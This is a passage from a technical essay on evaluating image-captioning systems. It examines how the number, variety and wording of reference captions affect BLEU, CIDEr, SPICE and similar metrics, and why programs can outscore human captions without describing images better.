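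BLEU-1, ROUGE-1 and CIDEr all became more accurate over roughly the first ten references. ROUGE-1 agreed with people on 63% of the pairs with one reference and 77% with five. ROUGE-1 and CIDEr continued to improve until about 50 references, then began to level off. BLEU-1 became less accurate after the first ten or so.

Sampling theory explains the levelling off. CIDEr and ROUGE-1 combine evidence from all the references, and the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. With five references, the error is 45% of what it is with one. With 50 it is 14%, and with 100 it is 10%. Going from 50 references to 100 therefore takes ten times as many new captions as going from five to ten, and reduces the error much less.

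Vedantam and colleagues attribute BLEU-1's decline to its use of the best match, because a candidate is more likely to match a poor reference when there are more of them. Pooling the references makes this worse, since a bad caption can match one word from each of several references. Good and bad captions then both score close to the maximum. Among the systems on the COCO server in 2017, BLEU-1 scores ranged from 72.0 to 80.2 with five references, but only from 90.0 to 95.2 with 40. BLEU-4 scores were further from the maximum, and their range widened from 31.3–36.9 to 59.7–68.5.

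More references don't always make BLEU less accurate. *LCEval* (2020) repeated the test on PASCAL-50S and found that BLEU and SPICE both kept improving up to 50 references. The paper's own metric, a small neural network that combines many comparisons between captions, improved from 74.0% with one reference to 80.4% with 12, then declined. The paper attributes the decline to the comparisons that keep only the closest reference.

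### Separating the metric from the references

With 48 references, CIDEr matched human judgments on 84% of the pairs in PASCAL-50S. Vedantam and colleagues compare this with 76% for BLEU-1 and 74% for ROUGE-1 with five references, the usual number at the time, so both the metric and the number of references differ. When Anderson and colleagues gave every metric five references, the differences were much smaller: 80.8% for METEOR, 78.9% for CIDEr, 78.8% for SPICE, 77.7% for BLEU-1 and 77.3% for ROUGE-L. CIDEr was only about one point better than BLEU-1, so most of its eight-point lead came from the extra references.

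CIDEr did make better use of them than METEOR. This table combines the five-reference results of Anderson and colleagues with the results that Vedantam and colleagues report for the full set of references:

| Pair of candidate captions | CIDEr, 5 | CIDEr, 48 | METEOR, 5 | METEOR, 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct human captions | 61.9% | 71.8% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| A correct human caption and one for another image | 98.0% | 99.7% | 98.1% | 99.3% |
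| A human caption and a program's | 91.0% | 92.1% | 94.2% | 96.4% |
| Two programs' captions | 64.6% | 72.2% | 66.8% | 67.7% |
| All pairs | 78.9% | 84.0% | 80.8% | 82.2% |

The papers used different software, and Anderson and colleagues counted ties as correct, so differences of a point or two mean little. But CIDEr improved by 10 points on pairs of correct human captions and by almost 8 on pairs of machine-generated captions. Five references are enough to recognise a caption that belongs to another image. Additional references help when choosing between two plausible captions, because that requires a better estimate of what most people would write. METEOR, which uses only the best match, gained about one point on these difficult pairs.

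The test favours large sets of references, because people had compared the candidates with the same 48 captions that the metrics used. A metric with five references uses only a small sample of the captions on which people based their judgments. Vedantam and colleagues also ran a stricter version, in which people judged the candidates against 24 captions and the metrics used the other 24 as references. CIDEr was still correct on 82% of the pairs, compared with 90% for people doing the same task.

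Because the judges never saw the images, neither version can show that more references make CIDEr better at recognising true or thorough captions.

### Are better references worth more than extra ones?

Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, studied 22 machine translation systems that had translated English news into German for a 2019 competition. Each sentence had one reference translation. The researchers paid for a second, then had other linguists paraphrase both.

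In a trial with 100 sentences, the linguists changed very little. Freitag and colleagues therefore told them to paraphrase as much as possible, using synonyms and different sentence structures. For example, one headline is about church bells falling silent as churches in Harlem struggle. The original translation follows the English word order, while one paraphrase reverses that order and says that the problems of Harlem's churches silence the bells.

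The researchers then measured how closely BLEU's ranking of the systems matched the human ranking, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order:

| References | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|
| Original translation | 0.72 |
| Second translation | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of the original | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the second translation | 0.77 |
| Both translations | 0.75 |
| Both paraphrases | 0.79 |
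| All four | 0.75 |

One paraphrase worked better than two ordinary translations, and combining all four references was no better than combining the two translations. For the 2018 competition, replacing the translation with a paraphrase raised the correlation from 0.75 to 0.91.

BLEU scores fell sharply at the same time. The system that people rated highest scored 43.6 against the original translation and 15.1 against its paraphrase. But three other systems scored 44.8 or more against the original, including the one that people ranked fourth, which came first with 46.0. Against the paraphrase, the system that people rated highest narrowly came first.

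Freitag and colleagues attribute this to "translationese", the tendency of translators to keep the structure of the source sentence. Programs that translate phrase by phrase produce the same structure and get credit for it. With the original references, the top system's most frequent four-word match, counting punctuation marks as words, was the German for ", he said.", which it matched 28 times. With the paraphrases, the most frequent matches included "Wheeling, West Virginia", which carries much more of the meaning. A second ordinary translation doesn't remove the bias, because its translator probably followed the source too. Adding paraphrases to ordinary translations also has little effect, because BLEU still counts all the old matches.

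People gave the original translations an average of 85.3 out of 100 for accuracy and the paraphrases 81.8, although Freitag and colleagues suspect that raters find it harder to judge a sentence whose structure differs from the source. A reference can evidently be a slightly worse translation and still be more useful for comparing systems.

### Do paraphrases help with captions?

Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, tried a cheaper way to add references on several tasks, including captioning. They had GPT-3.5 reword each reference in ten ways, for example by changing the word order, style or formality. They then used GPT-3.5 to check the new sentences, and it rated 94.6% as keeping the original meaning.

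On PASCAL-50S, Tang and colleagues started with one human caption per image, added ten rewordings of it, and used the highest score across these references. SPICE became 3.6 percentage points better at choosing between a correct human caption and one for another image, and 2.9 points better at choosing between a human caption and one written by a program. BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L and CIDEr also improved on every type of pair. In a separate test on translation, the gains for newer metrics based on neural networks began to level off as rewordings were added, and Tang and colleagues suggest that using more than 20 may not be worthwhile.

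Averaging the scores over the rewordings worked less well than taking the highest score. For individual Chinese-to-English translations, taking the highest score raised the average correlation with human ratings by 2.9 points, while averaging the scores lowered it by 1.1. Tang and colleagues suggest that poor rewordings add noise to the average. This doesn't contradict the case for averaging in CIDEr, because ten human captions show how many people mention a detail, while ten rewordings of one caption only repeat one person's choice of details.

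The same difference limits how far the translation results apply to captions, which vary in content as well as wording. Paraphrasing could help a program that writes "pan" when the reference has "pot", but no faithful paraphrase of "A cow is standing in a field" will mention the cow's horns.

Captions contain stock phrases such as "standing on top of a", which can raise a BLEU score much as the German for "he said" can in translation. These phrases aren't translationese in the strict sense, because captions have no source sentence. Heavily paraphrased references might reduce this effect on BLEU, but CIDEr would probably benefit less because its rarity weights already discount common phrases.

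For a metric to credit details missing from the existing references, new references must include those details, not just reword the same content. Cho and colleagues collected detailed references, also only five per image, and these favoured a different program than COCO's references did. Researchers who can afford only five captions per image may gain more from asking for the details they care about than from collecting another 35 under COCO's instructions.

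## Why can machine captions outscore human ones?

Caption metrics can score machine captions above human ones even when people judge the human ones to be better. In the 2015 COCO competition, human judges ranked captions written by people above those of all 15 programs, but CIDEr ranked the human captions seventh and METEOR fourth. Of the metrics that Anderson and colleagues compared, only SPICE ranked them first.

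SPICE can also score each kind of statement separately. The human captions scored 0.095 on numbers, such as "two women", while the best program scored 0.033. The best program scored slightly higher than people on colours, 0.063 to 0.055.

Machine captions later outscored human ones even on SPICE, which had earlier ranked human captions first. Agrawal and colleagues report that Up-Down, the system from the 2017 paper on bottom-up attention, scored 21.0 on SPICE and 116.2 on CIDEr on COCO, while human captions scored 19.8 and 85.4. A few years later, according to Kasai and colleagues, human captions were 250th on the COCO leaderboard, which ranks entries by CIDEr with 40 references.

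### How large is the gap?

Chan and colleagues estimated a held-out human score for COCO and three video datasets. For each image or clip, they picked one human caption at random as the candidate and used the others as references. They repeated this 750 times and averaged the results, then compared them with the published scores of leading programs:

| Dataset | BLEU-4, people | BLEU-4, program | METEOR, people | METEOR, program | CIDEr, people | CIDEr, program |
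|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSVD (video) | 45.3 | 64.4 | 37.0 | 41.9 | 103.8 | 111.5 |
| MSR-VTT (video) | 20.9 | 47.2 | 24.7 | 31.2 | 42.6 | 60.0 |
| VATEX (video) | 23.4 | 34.2 | 24.9 | 23.5 | 61.1 | 57.6 |
| COCO (images) | 15.2 | 41.0 | 22.8 | 31.1 | 78.8 | 140.9 |

The programs outscored people on every metric on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, VATEX, people scored higher on METEOR and CIDEr. VATEX was the newest dataset, so researchers had spent less time improving programs on it. It also has the longest captions.

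The COCO comparison is slightly unfair to people. Each human caption is scored against the other four, while a program's caption is normally scored against all five, and BLEU and METEOR scores rise with the number of references. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge they can't be certain they split the text into words the same way as the papers that reported the programs' scores.

These differences may matter a good deal. Kasai and colleagues scored human and machine captions against the same four references. Human captions scored 111.5 on CIDEr, much higher than the 78.8 in the table, while their best program scored 141.8, almost the same as the one in the table. The program's lead on COCO was therefore about 30 points in their study, compared with about 62 in the table. The size of the lead is uncertain, but it was large in both studies.

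### The claim of human parity on nocaps

The nocaps dataset at first looked like an exception. When Agrawal and colleagues compared one human caption of each image with the other ten, the human captions scored 85.3 on CIDEr, while the best program scored 73.1. As far as the researchers knew, nocaps was the only captioning benchmark on which people still outscored the leading programs.

Up-Down scored about 31 points higher than people on COCO but about 32 points lower on the nocaps validation images (55.3 against 87.1). It had learned from COCO's captions how people describe familiar scenes, but those captions rarely or never named many of the objects in nocaps.

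The people who wrote the nocaps captions had a further advantage, because they saw a list of the objects in each image. When Agrawal and colleagues gave their best program the correct objects too, its CIDEr score on the validation images rose from 74.3 to 83.3, closing most of the gap with the human score. The correct objects evidently helped much less on SPICE, where the program's score rose only from 11.2 to 11.8, still well below the human score of 14.2.

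In 2020, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *VIVO*, described a program that first learned object names from 1.7 million labelled images and then learned to write sentences from COCO's captions. These are its results on the nocaps test images:

| Objects in the image | CIDEr, VIVO | CIDEr, people | SPICE, VIVO | SPICE, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only objects common in COCO | 89.0 | 80.6 | 12.9 | 15.0 |
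| Both common and new objects | 87.8 | 84.6 | 12.6 | 14.7 |
| Only new objects | 80.1 | 91.6 | 11.1 | 14.2 |
| All images | 86.6 | 85.3 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

Microsoft, where the researchers worked, announced that the program had achieved human parity and that its captions were "more descriptive and accurate" than people's. Microsoft's *Novel object captioning surpasses human performance on benchmarks*, a post about the research, bases the claim on the CIDEr score. The program led people by 1.3 points, and that lead came from images with familiar objects. On images with only new objects, the kind nocaps was designed to test, people were 11.5 points ahead. People also scored higher on SPICE for every group of images.

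The program's lead depended on training it to get high CIDEr scores. This final stage of training raised its CIDEr score on the validation images from 85.3 to 88.3, above the human score of 87.1. Its SPICE score barely rose, from 12.2 to 12.4. A later Microsoft system widened the lead on the test images, with a CIDEr score of 92.5.

Human raters, by contrast, scored human captions higher. *Paraphrasing Is All You Need for Novel Object Captioning* (2022) reports a study in which 24 people rated captions of 60 nocaps images without being told who or what had written them. One of the programs was a reconstruction of VinVL+VIVO, a successor to Hu and colleagues' program. Its captions scored 3.70 out of 5 for correctness and 3.46 for detail, compared with 4.44 and 4.18 for human captions. The paper's text and table disagree about which scores belong to which scale, but human captions scored higher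 on every scale. Raters thought people had written 25% of the program's captions, compared with 53% of the human ones.

The paper's own program got ratings much closer to those for people, with 4.33 for correctness and 4.24 for detail. Its CIDEr score was 9 points higher than theirs. With only 60 images, the ratings can't show whether the program or people did better, but they offer little support for a lead that large.

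### Why the typical caption wins

A program can outscore people without describing images any better. Suppose half of all writers would caption a picture with X, a quarter with Y and a quarter with Z. Suppose also that the metric averages a caption's similarity to each reference, as CIDEr does, and that similarity is 1 for identical captions and 0 otherwise.

Caption X then has an expected score of 0.5, because half of the references are also X. Captions Y and Z each have an expected score of 0.25. A program that always writes X expects 0.5. A person picked at random sometimes writes Y or Z, and expects less:

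0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.375

The same holds for any set of captions and any measure of similarity:

score of a caption = sum over all captions of (share of writers who write it × its similarity to the candidate)

human score = sum over all captions of (share of writers who write it × its score)

The human score is therefore the average score of all the captions people write. The most typical caption has the highest score, which can't be lower than the average, so it at least matches the human score. The two are equal only if all the captions people write score the same. The human score is also the average similarity between two people's captions, which is reference agreement measured with the metric's formula.

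Even a program that imitated people perfectly would score lower than one that always wrote X. The imitating program would write X, Y and Z in the same proportions as people, so its expected score would be the same as theirs, 0.375. Variety lowers its score even though each caption is one that some person would have written.

A program can score even higher by combining captions. With many references, the highest possible CIDEr score in this example is √0.375 ≈ 0.61, which a caption could approach by mixing words from X, Y and Z. The square root of a number between 0 and 1 is larger than the number itself, so the maximum is above the human score whenever people disagree.

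Typical captions also have an advantage if the metric keeps only the best match. With four references, X has a 94% chance of matching at least one, while Y and Z have a 68% chance each. A caption from a randomly chosen person has an 81% chance. The advantage shrinks as references are added, because 40 references will almost certainly include all three captions.

This arithmetic shows only that a high-scoring caption exists. Captioning programs have an advantage in finding one because they learn from hundreds of thousands of captions which words people are most likely to use, and then usually write a very probable sentence. A person writing a caption sees only the picture, not the other writers' captions. Up-Down outscored people on COCO even though Agrawal and colleagues trained it only to imitate captions, not to raise its CIDEr score.

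One of Chan and colleagues' examples is a video about a noodle dish. The human caption with the highest average BLEU-4 score is generic, and so is the one closest in meaning to the average of all the captions. Other writers mentioned shrimp, bean sprouts or the decorative bands on a pair of chopsticks. Chan and colleagues found that such captions tended to be generic throughout their data. A program captioned the noodle video "there is a man is talking about a dish". That caption's BLEU-4 score was 0.467, higher than the human average of 0.403, although every writer who mentioned the speaker's sex described a woman or a girl.

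However, a typical caption can also be better than an unusual one. If one writer in five mistakes an airport for a bowling rink, a program that follows the majority avoids the mistake. A person may also misspell a word, miss an important object or rush. Choosing the typical caption filters out these errors along with unusual but accurate observations, and we can't tell from the score which of the two put the machine ahead.

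### What happens as the references become more varied?

If people write very different captions for the same image, a random human caption has less in common with the others, so its score should fall. Chan and colleagues tested this with a language model that turns sentences into vectors, with similar meanings close together. For each image or clip, they measured the distance between every pair of captions and calculated the variance of these distances. As the variance rose, the BLEU-4 score of held-out human captions fell, at a different rate for each dataset.

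Variance is an imperfect measure of disagreement here, because five captions that all differed from each other by the same large amount would have a variance of zero. But Chan and colleagues report that the distance from a caption to its nearest neighbour also grew as the variance rose, which would make a close match less likely.

They conclude that this effect allows leading programs to outscore people. They suggest that programs avoid it by following a subset of similar captions and ignoring the rest, but the curve covers only human captions, so it can't confirm this. Programs are unlikely to avoid the effect completely, because varied references also lower the highest score that any caption can get. For CIDEr, if the average similarity between many references falls from 0.50 to 0.25, the human score halves, but the highest possible score, which an ideal program would get, falls only from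 0.71 to 0.50.

Chan and colleagues call the result a "catch-22" for anyone collecting captions. Similar references repeat the same information, so programs trained on them learn to write bland captions. Varied references contain more information, but a good caption may match few of them, which makes it harder to identify with the metric.

As evidence, they cite two teams working on video captions, Perez-Martin and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, who found that training on fewer reference captions raised their programs' scores. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the smaller set being less varied, which lets a program learn just a few similar ways of describing each clip. If they are right, the scores rose because the programs had learned less about how people describe things.

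The dilemma is more convincing for the variety of captions than for their number. In experiments by Vedantam and colleagues, CIDEr and ROUGE-1 became more accurate with up to about 50 references. Chan and colleagues write that adding captions makes metrics less accurate, but they also write in their supplement that more references would let BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE capture more of the variation. The dilemma also assumes that researchers train and test on the same captions, but they could train a program on one set and test it on another.

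### Were the machine captions actually better?

Kasai and colleagues tested whether programs that outscored people on COCO also wrote better captions. For each of 500 test images, they shuffled one human caption with captions from four programs so that raters didn't know the source of each. One rater scored each caption on the five-point scales for truth and coverage, and another checked the scores. The raters' agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.86 for truth and 0.82 for coverage.

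The total score is the average of truth and coverage, minus penalties for poor English, excessive length and inappropriate comments about people. Raters corrected mistakes before judging coverage, to avoid penalising them twice. If a caption called an otter a dog, it lost points for truth, but raters judged its coverage as though it had said "otter".

| Source | Truth | Coverage | Total | BLEU | SPICE | CIDEr |
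|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.82 | 4.35 | 4.56 | 26.2 | 23.7 | 111.5 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 4.25 | 33.3 | 26.4 | 141.8 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 4.21 | 32.3 | 25.6 | 138.4 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 4.06 | 31.6 | 24.3 | 128.5 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 28.4 | 21.0 | 110.7 |

Human captions were the best on both truth and coverage, but BLEU and ROUGE ranked them last, and SPICE and CIDEr ranked them fourth out of five. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words by meaning, also ranked them last. Only CLIPScore, which compares the caption with the image and uses no references, ranked them first, and only narrowly (0.791 to 0.784 for VinVL-large). A version of CLIPScore that also uses references gave human and VinVL-large captions the same score.

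CIDEr ranked the four programs in the same order as the raters and went wrong only when comparing programs with people. The programs all learned from COCO's captions and tend to use typical wording, so differences in typicality probably distort comparisons between programs less than comparisons with people.

Human captions led VinVL-large's by 0.38 points on coverage and 0.28 on truth. We would expect the larger gap in coverage if programs score well by writing typical captions. For a photograph of a celebrating tennis player, three of the programs wrote "A man holding a tennis racket on a tennis court", which got 5 for truth but 3 for coverage. The human caption, "A tennis player shows controlled excitement while a crowd watches", got 5 for both. In another photograph a boy is wearing a tie but no shirt, and three of the programs described him as wearing a shirt, as people with ties usually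 do. In both cases, the typical description left out or contradicted what made the picture unusual.

The human captions weren't always better. One described a black cat on a pink piece of luggage and scored 4 for truth because the suitcase is red. Three programs got the colour right and scored 5 on both scales. Human captions were the best on both scales for 327 of the 500 images, apparently counting ties, and VinVL-large's captions were the best for 180.

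The ratings could be biased, because the raters were four of the paper's authors, who had also devised the scales and may have recognised human captions by their style. But shuffling the captions reduced this risk, and the human lead of 0.31 in the total score is well outside the margins of error, which are 0.04 or less. These programs had higher CIDEr scores than people, but their captions were not better.

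### Have newer models overtaken people?

The programs in that study date from 2021 or earlier, so its results don't show how people compare with current models. COCO's writers had little reason to study a picture closely. Their captions averaged 4.82 for truth, which leaves little room for improvement, but a model could easily beat their 4.35 for coverage by mentioning more of what the picture shows.

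Recent comparisons suggest that the best models have caught up with human writers, at least on detailed captions. *CapArena* (2025) had people choose the better of two captions, drawn from 14 models and human writers. It concludes that leading models such as GPT-4o matched or surpassed humans for the first time, while open models lagged behind. The images mostly showed everyday scenes. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since.

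The raters in *MONET* who preferred long model captions to the original ones were asked to consider whether a caption used precise language or was vague and generic. That criterion would put COCO's caption writers at a disadvantage, because their instructions discouraged minor details.

Hiding whether a person or a model wrote a caption may not make comparisons fair. *RubiCap* (2026) had expert annotators compare captions from four models with human-written reference captions, labelled only A and B. The annotators noticed that people capitalised words inconsistently, while one model often produced nested bullet points that were hard to read. After seeing a few such captions, a rater can probably guess the source of the next one. Raters may also like or dislike a layout regardless of what the caption says.

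If current models do write better captions than COCO's workers, CIDEr often ranks the two in the wrong order. Human captions score 85.4 with five references, while the longer captions in the study by Sarto and colleagues scored below 50. CIDEr has also scored programs above people even though the programs wrote worse captions.

### How to tell typicality from quality

A program could outscore people because its captions are more typical, better, or both. Several experiments could distinguish between these explanations.

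Researchers could test whether programs outscore people because their captions are more typical. They could collect ten human captions of each image, pick the most typical of five, and score it against the other five. If it scores about as high as the program's caption, typicality is enough to explain the program's lead over a random person. If the program still scores much higher, it must be doing something more, such as combining several people's wording. Raters who can see the image could then judge whether the typical human captions are better or worse than random human ones.

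The reverse test takes the advantage away from the program by having it write captions at random according to their estimated probabilities, instead of choosing a very probable one. If the program's lead came from typicality, it should shrink or disappear. Random choices also produce more mistakes, so raters would have to check that the captions were still accurate. Chan and colleagues propose going further and comparing several of a program's captions with the whole set of human ones.

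Researchers could also have new writers, given different instructions, caption the same images and use those captions as references. A program that writes better captions than people should keep its lead, while one that has only learned the style of COCO's captions should lose much of it. Up-Down scored well above people on COCO but well below them on nocaps, which fits the second case. However, nocaps also has different images, so the new references may not be what caused the drop.

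The most direct test is still to have people who can see the image rate the captions. A fair comparison gives the human writers and the model the same instructions, the same length limit and enough time, and formats their captions the same way. Raters should score truth and coverage separately, as Kasai and colleagues did, because a long caption may gain on coverage while adding false details. If the model's captions score higher on both under those conditions, they are better, whatever their CIDEr score.

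## Why do scores move between datasets?

Even people's own captions get very different scores on different datasets. When Chan and colleagues scored randomly chosen human captions against the other human captions of the same image or video clip, BLEU-4 was three times as high on one dataset as on another:

| Dataset | References per item | Words per caption | Captions with no exact duplicate | BLEU-4, people | CIDEr, people |
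|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSVD (video) | about 35 to 41 | 7.0 | 85.3% | 45.3 | 103.8 |
| VATEX (video) | 10 | 15.3 | 100% | 23.4 | 61.1 |
| MSR-VTT (video) | 20 | 9.3 | 92.7% | 20.9 | 42.6 |
| COCO (images) | 5 | 11.3 | 99.9% | 15.2 | 78.8 |

People wrote all of these captions, so the differences between datasets can't come from model quality. A model tested on MSVD and COCO would face the same differences regardless of how well it captions.

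### The number of references and how far they agree

BLEU-4 is highest for MSVD, where people often wrote identical captions, and lowest for COCO, where they almost never did. But MSVD also has the most references and COCO the fewest, so either difference could explain the scores. The share of duplicates is also an imperfect measure of agreement, because exact duplicates were removed from VATEX.

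Researchers can isolate the effect of the number of references by changing it while keeping the items and writers the same. Chan and colleagues did this by scoring human captions against random samples of each dataset's references. BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE rose as the samples grew, and in most cases they were still rising when there were no more references to add. CIDEr fell slightly.

Most of the gap between COCO and MSVD in the table probably comes from the number of references. On the COCO images that have 40 references, human captions score 47.1 on BLEU-4, slightly above MSVD's 45.3 with a similar number. The images and the software differ, so the close match may be partly luck. On CIDEr, which depends much less on the number of references, COCO comes second instead of last.

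VATEX scores higher than MSR-VTT on both metrics despite having half as many references, so the number of references can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that MSR-VTT's clips contain two shots on average, so writers can describe different moments. Writers also choose different levels of detail. For a clip from a Muppets cartoon, one person wrote "kermit judges gonzo and another muppet baby" and another wrote "cartoons are being displayed". The human captions for that clip had an average BLEU-4 score of 0.07, compared with 0.18 for a VATEX clip of three men on a beach, where all the writers mentioned cartwheels.

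### Satellite images with near-identical captions

Some of the highest published scores come from remote sensing, where programs describe satellite and aerial photographs. The M² Transformer, a captioning program from 2020, has a CIDEr score of 131.2 on COCO, according to Sarto and colleagues. *Semantic-Spatial Feature Fusion with Dynamic Graph Refinement for Remote Sensing Image Captioning* (2025) lists its results on three remote-sensing datasets:

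| Dataset | Images | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | more than 120,000 | 39.1 | 29.2 | 131.2 |
| RSICD | 10,921 | 41.6 | 32.7 | 258.6 |
| Sydney-Captions | 613 | 66.3 | 44.2 | 275.4 |
| UCM-Captions | 2,100 | 80.9 | 51.1 | 418.4 |

Only the program's design is the same throughout this table. Researchers trained it separately on each type of image, and the references and possibly the software also differ. So a CIDEr score three times as high on UCM-Captions doesn't mean that the program describes satellite photographs three times as well as everyday scenes.

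The reference captions for each image in UCM-Captions are very similar. *SD-RSIC* (2020) prints the five captions of one photograph. Two of them read "Two storage tanks and a red house are surrounded by plants," and the other three rearrange much the same words. *Exploring Models and Data for Remote Sensing Image Caption Generation* (2017), which introduced RSICD, criticised UCM-Captions and Sydney-Captions because their captions vary in sentence pattern but don't reflect the different things people notice. The images in UCM-Captions are also repetitive, with 100 photographs of each of 21 types of land, so a program that recognises the type can often reuse a stock sentence.

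RSICD contains even more exact repetition, yet its scores are lower. According to *Bootstrapping Interactive Image-Text Alignment for Remote Sensing Image Captioning* (2023), the dataset originally had 24,333 captions, about two per image. Its creators randomly copied existing captions until every image had five, for a total of 54,605. As a result, according to *Semantic-Spatial Feature Fusion*, 44.4% of the images have five identical references and 6.6% have five different ones.

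RSICD has five reference captions per image, but only about two are distinct, and the rest are random copies. Copying affects scores differently from collecting five similar captions. If an image has two distinct captions, each makes up half of the five references on average, so copying doesn't change the expected CIDEr score of a program's caption. Copies don't raise BLEU, METEOR or ROUGE-L scores either, whereas new captions could, by adding more wording to match. This may be why the M² Transformer's BLEU-4 score is almost the same on RSICD as on COCO, although its CIDEr score is twice as high on RSICD.

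Duplicate references would also inflate a held-out human score. If all five references are identical, the one treated as the candidate matches the other four exactly and gets the highest possible CIDEr-D score, 10 (1,000 on the scale papers usually use). Researchers would have to remove the duplicates before using that score to judge how much people agree.

### Length

A program that learns to write ten-word captions will lose points on a dataset with longer references, even if its captions are just as accurate. CIDEr-D multiplies the similarity by 0.61 when the caption and reference differ in length by six words, and by 0.14 when they differ by twelve. The next table shows this multiplier for a ten-word caption, assuming every reference has its dataset's average length, with BLEU's brevity penalty for comparison.

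| Dataset | Average words | CIDEr-D multiplier | BLEU multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 10.5 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| TextCaps | 12.4 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| VizWiz-Captions | 13.0 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| VATEX (video) | 15.3 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Localized Narratives | 36.5 | 0.00006 | 0.07 |

BLEU penalizes captions slightly shorter than the references more harshly than CIDEr-D does. BLEU's penalty is often milder in practice than in the table, because it uses the reference closest in length. CIDEr-D applies its penalty to every reference, so uneven reference lengths lower the score even if the average length is right. With references of 8, 10 and 22 words, CIDEr-D's multipliers for a ten-word caption are 0.95, 1.00 and 0.14, an average of 0.69.

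*CoRe* (2026) scored one model's captions of COCO images against the same references twice, first in full and then with only the first sentence of each. The full captions averaged 43 words. Cutting them to one sentence raised CIDEr-D to 14.8 and left SPICE almost unchanged at 13.4. Models trained on COCO usually get a CIDEr-D of 100 or more, so the extra sentences explain only part of the low score.

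The researchers also had the model write four captions per image and choose the one it rated the best fit. The chosen captions tended to be about nine words longer, which raised SPICE by 1.06 points but lowered CIDEr-D. When the model could choose only among captions of similar length, both scores rose slightly. Without the length limit, a reader looking only at CIDEr-D would have concluded that choosing the best fit made the captions worse.

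### Rarity weights

CIDEr gives an n-gram more weight if fewer images have it in their references, so the score of a caption depends partly on pictures it doesn't describe. Suppose the candidate is "a dog catching a frisbee" and the reference is "people watch a dog". The only word they share, apart from "a", is "dog". If the other words keep a weight of 3, the single-word similarity depends entirely on how common dogs are in the rest of the dataset:

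| Dataset | Weight of "dog" | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Only photographs of dogs | 0 | 0 |
| Everyday scenes with many dogs | 2 | 0.18 |
| Scenes that rarely include a dog | 5 | 0.58 |

The size of the dataset also matters, even if each word is equally common in the larger and smaller versions. Lin and Vedantam's software treats a word that no reference contains as if it occurred for one image, so its weight is the logarithm of the number of images, which is 4.6 for 100 images and 8.5 for 5,000. If "dog" has a weight of 2, adding such a word to "a dog catching a frisbee" would lower its similarity to "people watch a dog" by 29% in the small set and 52% in the large one. A score on the first 1,000 images of a test set therefore differs from the score on all 5,000 for reasons beyond sampling noise, unless both use the same weights.

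The CIDEr formula from Vedantam and colleagues is undefined for a dataset of one image. Every n-gram in the references occurs for one image out of one, so its weight is log(1/1) = 0. Words missing from the references also get a weight of 0 in Lin and Vedantam's software. Every vector then has a length of zero, and the cosine is 0 ÷ 0. A CIDEr score for a single picture therefore requires weights from a larger collection.

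### How much is style?

A captioning model can describe a picture correctly but phrase the caption differently from the people who wrote the references. Kornblith and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of phrasing on scores by changing a model's wording without training it on COCO. The model had learned from web images with alt-text and images with simple labels. On COCO, it produced captions such as "a photo of the large giraffe" and scored 21.8 on CIDEr.

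The researchers then combined it with a language model, a program that predicts text. They showed the language model some of COCO's training captions, but none of the images. For each possible next word, they calculated:

score of a word = language model's probability × (probability with the image ÷ probability without the image)

The combined system scores each word by multiplying its probability in the language model, which supplies the style, by a ratio from the captioning program. The ratio is the word's probability with the image divided by its probability without it, so it shows how strongly the image suggests the word. Suppose the captioning program gives "photo" a probability of 60% with or without the image, and gives "giraffe" 5% with the image and 0.05% without it. On its own, the captioning program writes "photo". If the language model gives "photo" 2% and "giraffe" 0.2%, "photo"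 scores 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 and "giraffe" scores 0.002 × 100 = 0.2, so the combined system writes "giraffe".

| COCO captions shown to the language model | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | Right image picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 8.2 | 21.8 | 9.0% |
| 2 | 12.7 | 39.3 | 10.0% |
| 5 | 15.0 | 48.6 | 12.4% |
| 10 | 16.2 | 53.1 | 13.0% |
| 20 | 17.4 | 57.4 | 14.4% |
| 50 | 18.1 | 59.7 | 13.4% |

The captioning program, test images and references were the same in every row. The rise from 21.8 to 39.3 reflects both the addition of a language model, which probably also improved the grammar, and the two sample captions it was shown. The further rise to 59.7 came only from showing it 48 more captions, without images.

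The captions also became somewhat better at identifying their images, so style explains only part of the gain. CLIP ranked the right image among the top five for 32.5% of captions, up from 19.5%. But CIDEr doesn't track that improvement well. When the researchers instead used guided decoding to make the same program's captions more specific, CLIP picked the right image 21.2% of the time and CIDEr was only 22.9. The language model also introduced mistakes, such as "an elephant and a zebra in a field" for a picture of two elephants.

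Other programs also score higher when they learn COCO's wording. DeCap, which Kornblith and colleagues list for comparison, learns to write from captions alone. Its CIDEr score was 51.4 after training on 560 COCO captions and 91.2 after training on the full set of about 560,000.

Familiar wording raises some metrics more than others. *HIMEC* (2026) describes a program that reports changes between two satellite photographs of the same place. Its CIDEr score of 142.8 is close to those of three other programs (140.2 to 143.3), but its BLEU-4 score is only 49.0, while several recent programs score between 62.8 and 66.7. The paper suggests that informative words can still raise a CIDEr score when the phrasing differs, but the other programs' captions weren't available to check this.

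Chan and colleagues tried to measure how much of a score comes from words other than nouns and verbs. They replaced every noun and verb with a marker that could not match anything, then scored the human captions again. COCO's captions kept 52% of their BLEU-4 score and MSVD's kept 64%. These figures seem too high, because few runs of four words contain neither a noun nor a verb, so the masking may have missed some words. If the figures are roughly right, human captions in both datasets get much of their BLEU score from phrases that describe little of the picture.

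### Prompts, examples and fine-tuning

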